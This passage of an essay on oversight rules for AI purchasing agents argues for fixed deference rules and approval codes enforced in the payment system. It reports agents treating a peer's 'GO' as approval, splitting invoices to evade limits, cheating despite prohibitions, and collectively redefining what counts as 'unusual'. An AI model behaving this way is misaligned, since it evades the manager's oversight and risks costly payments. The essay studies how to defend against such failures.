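Under the rule, agents ask regardless of what they believe about her wishes, so a cascade that changes their beliefs doesn't change whether they ask. They may still form a mistaken belief about her wishes, but they keep getting the answers that would correct it. They also ask when she would rather they didn't. She can change the rule if she finds the questions tiresome, but until she does, it still applies even if other agents ignore it.

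Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. In its constitution, it asks Claude to generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other aims when they conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude is meant to do this even when it is confident in its own reasoning, and not to join other AI systems, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. But Anthropic reserves firm rules for a few especially serious cases and otherwise prefers to explain its reasons to Claude. An agent could respect human oversight in this sense and still pay an ordinary supplier without asking.

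OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, likewise relies on judgement for everyday decisions. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should normally treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. When the instructions don't cover a case, the model has to judge for itself, and a log of other agents' choices could influence its judgement.

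Both companies have also told their models to treat instructions that arrive in documents or tool outputs as information rather than commands. That should stop an agent from accepting "GO" from a peer as approval, as one did in July 2026. It would not stop a cascade, because agents in a cascade treat their peers' choices only as information. A fixed commitment goes further because it rules out using those choices even as evidence about whether to ask.

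The main objection to a deference rule is that an agent must still judge when it applies. If the agent has to ask about unusual payments, it must decide whether an advance of half the money is unusual. Forty such advances in the log, all made without asking, suggest that it isn't. Agents could therefore form a cascade about what "unusual" means while each believes it is following the rule. They might also learn from one another what counts as approval or when the manager counts as unavailable.

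One reply is to define the rule by facts that other agents' behaviour can't change, such as a first payment to a supplier, new bank details or any money paid in advance. Explicit wording seems to help, as it did in the procurement experiment by Okamoto and colleagues. But precise rules leave gaps, and an agent trying to avoid the question can split an invoice to stay under a limit. A clear prohibition isn't always enough either, as Vaid's experiments on cheating showed.

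The company can also build the rule into the payment system, so that it releases an unusual payment only after the manager approves it with a code that no agent holds. An agent's opinion about the rule would then matter much less. This works for payments because they all pass through one system, but much of what agents do has no such checkpoint.

A rule that depends on noticing a problem is weaker still. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a rule requiring coders to report any safety concern they found to the project manager, but it did not reliably close the gap. One likely reason is that coders who never ran the whole program had no concern to report. A purchasing rule should therefore require agents to check for new bank details and to ask when they find them.

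Another objection is that a broad rule could send the manager so many questions that she would approve everything without reading it, which would make her approval worthless as a check. This is a reason to limit the rule to payments where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, and to check a random sample of the rest.

Some cases will remain doubtful however carefully the company writes the rule. It could tell agents to ask when they are unsure, but a long log of refusals might make them feel sure. The company can prevent this by fixing the order of steps. The agent first decides from the payment and its instructions alone whether the rule covers the case, and the system records that decision before the agent opens the log. If the answer is yes or unclear, the agent asks, and nothing in the log can cancel the question.
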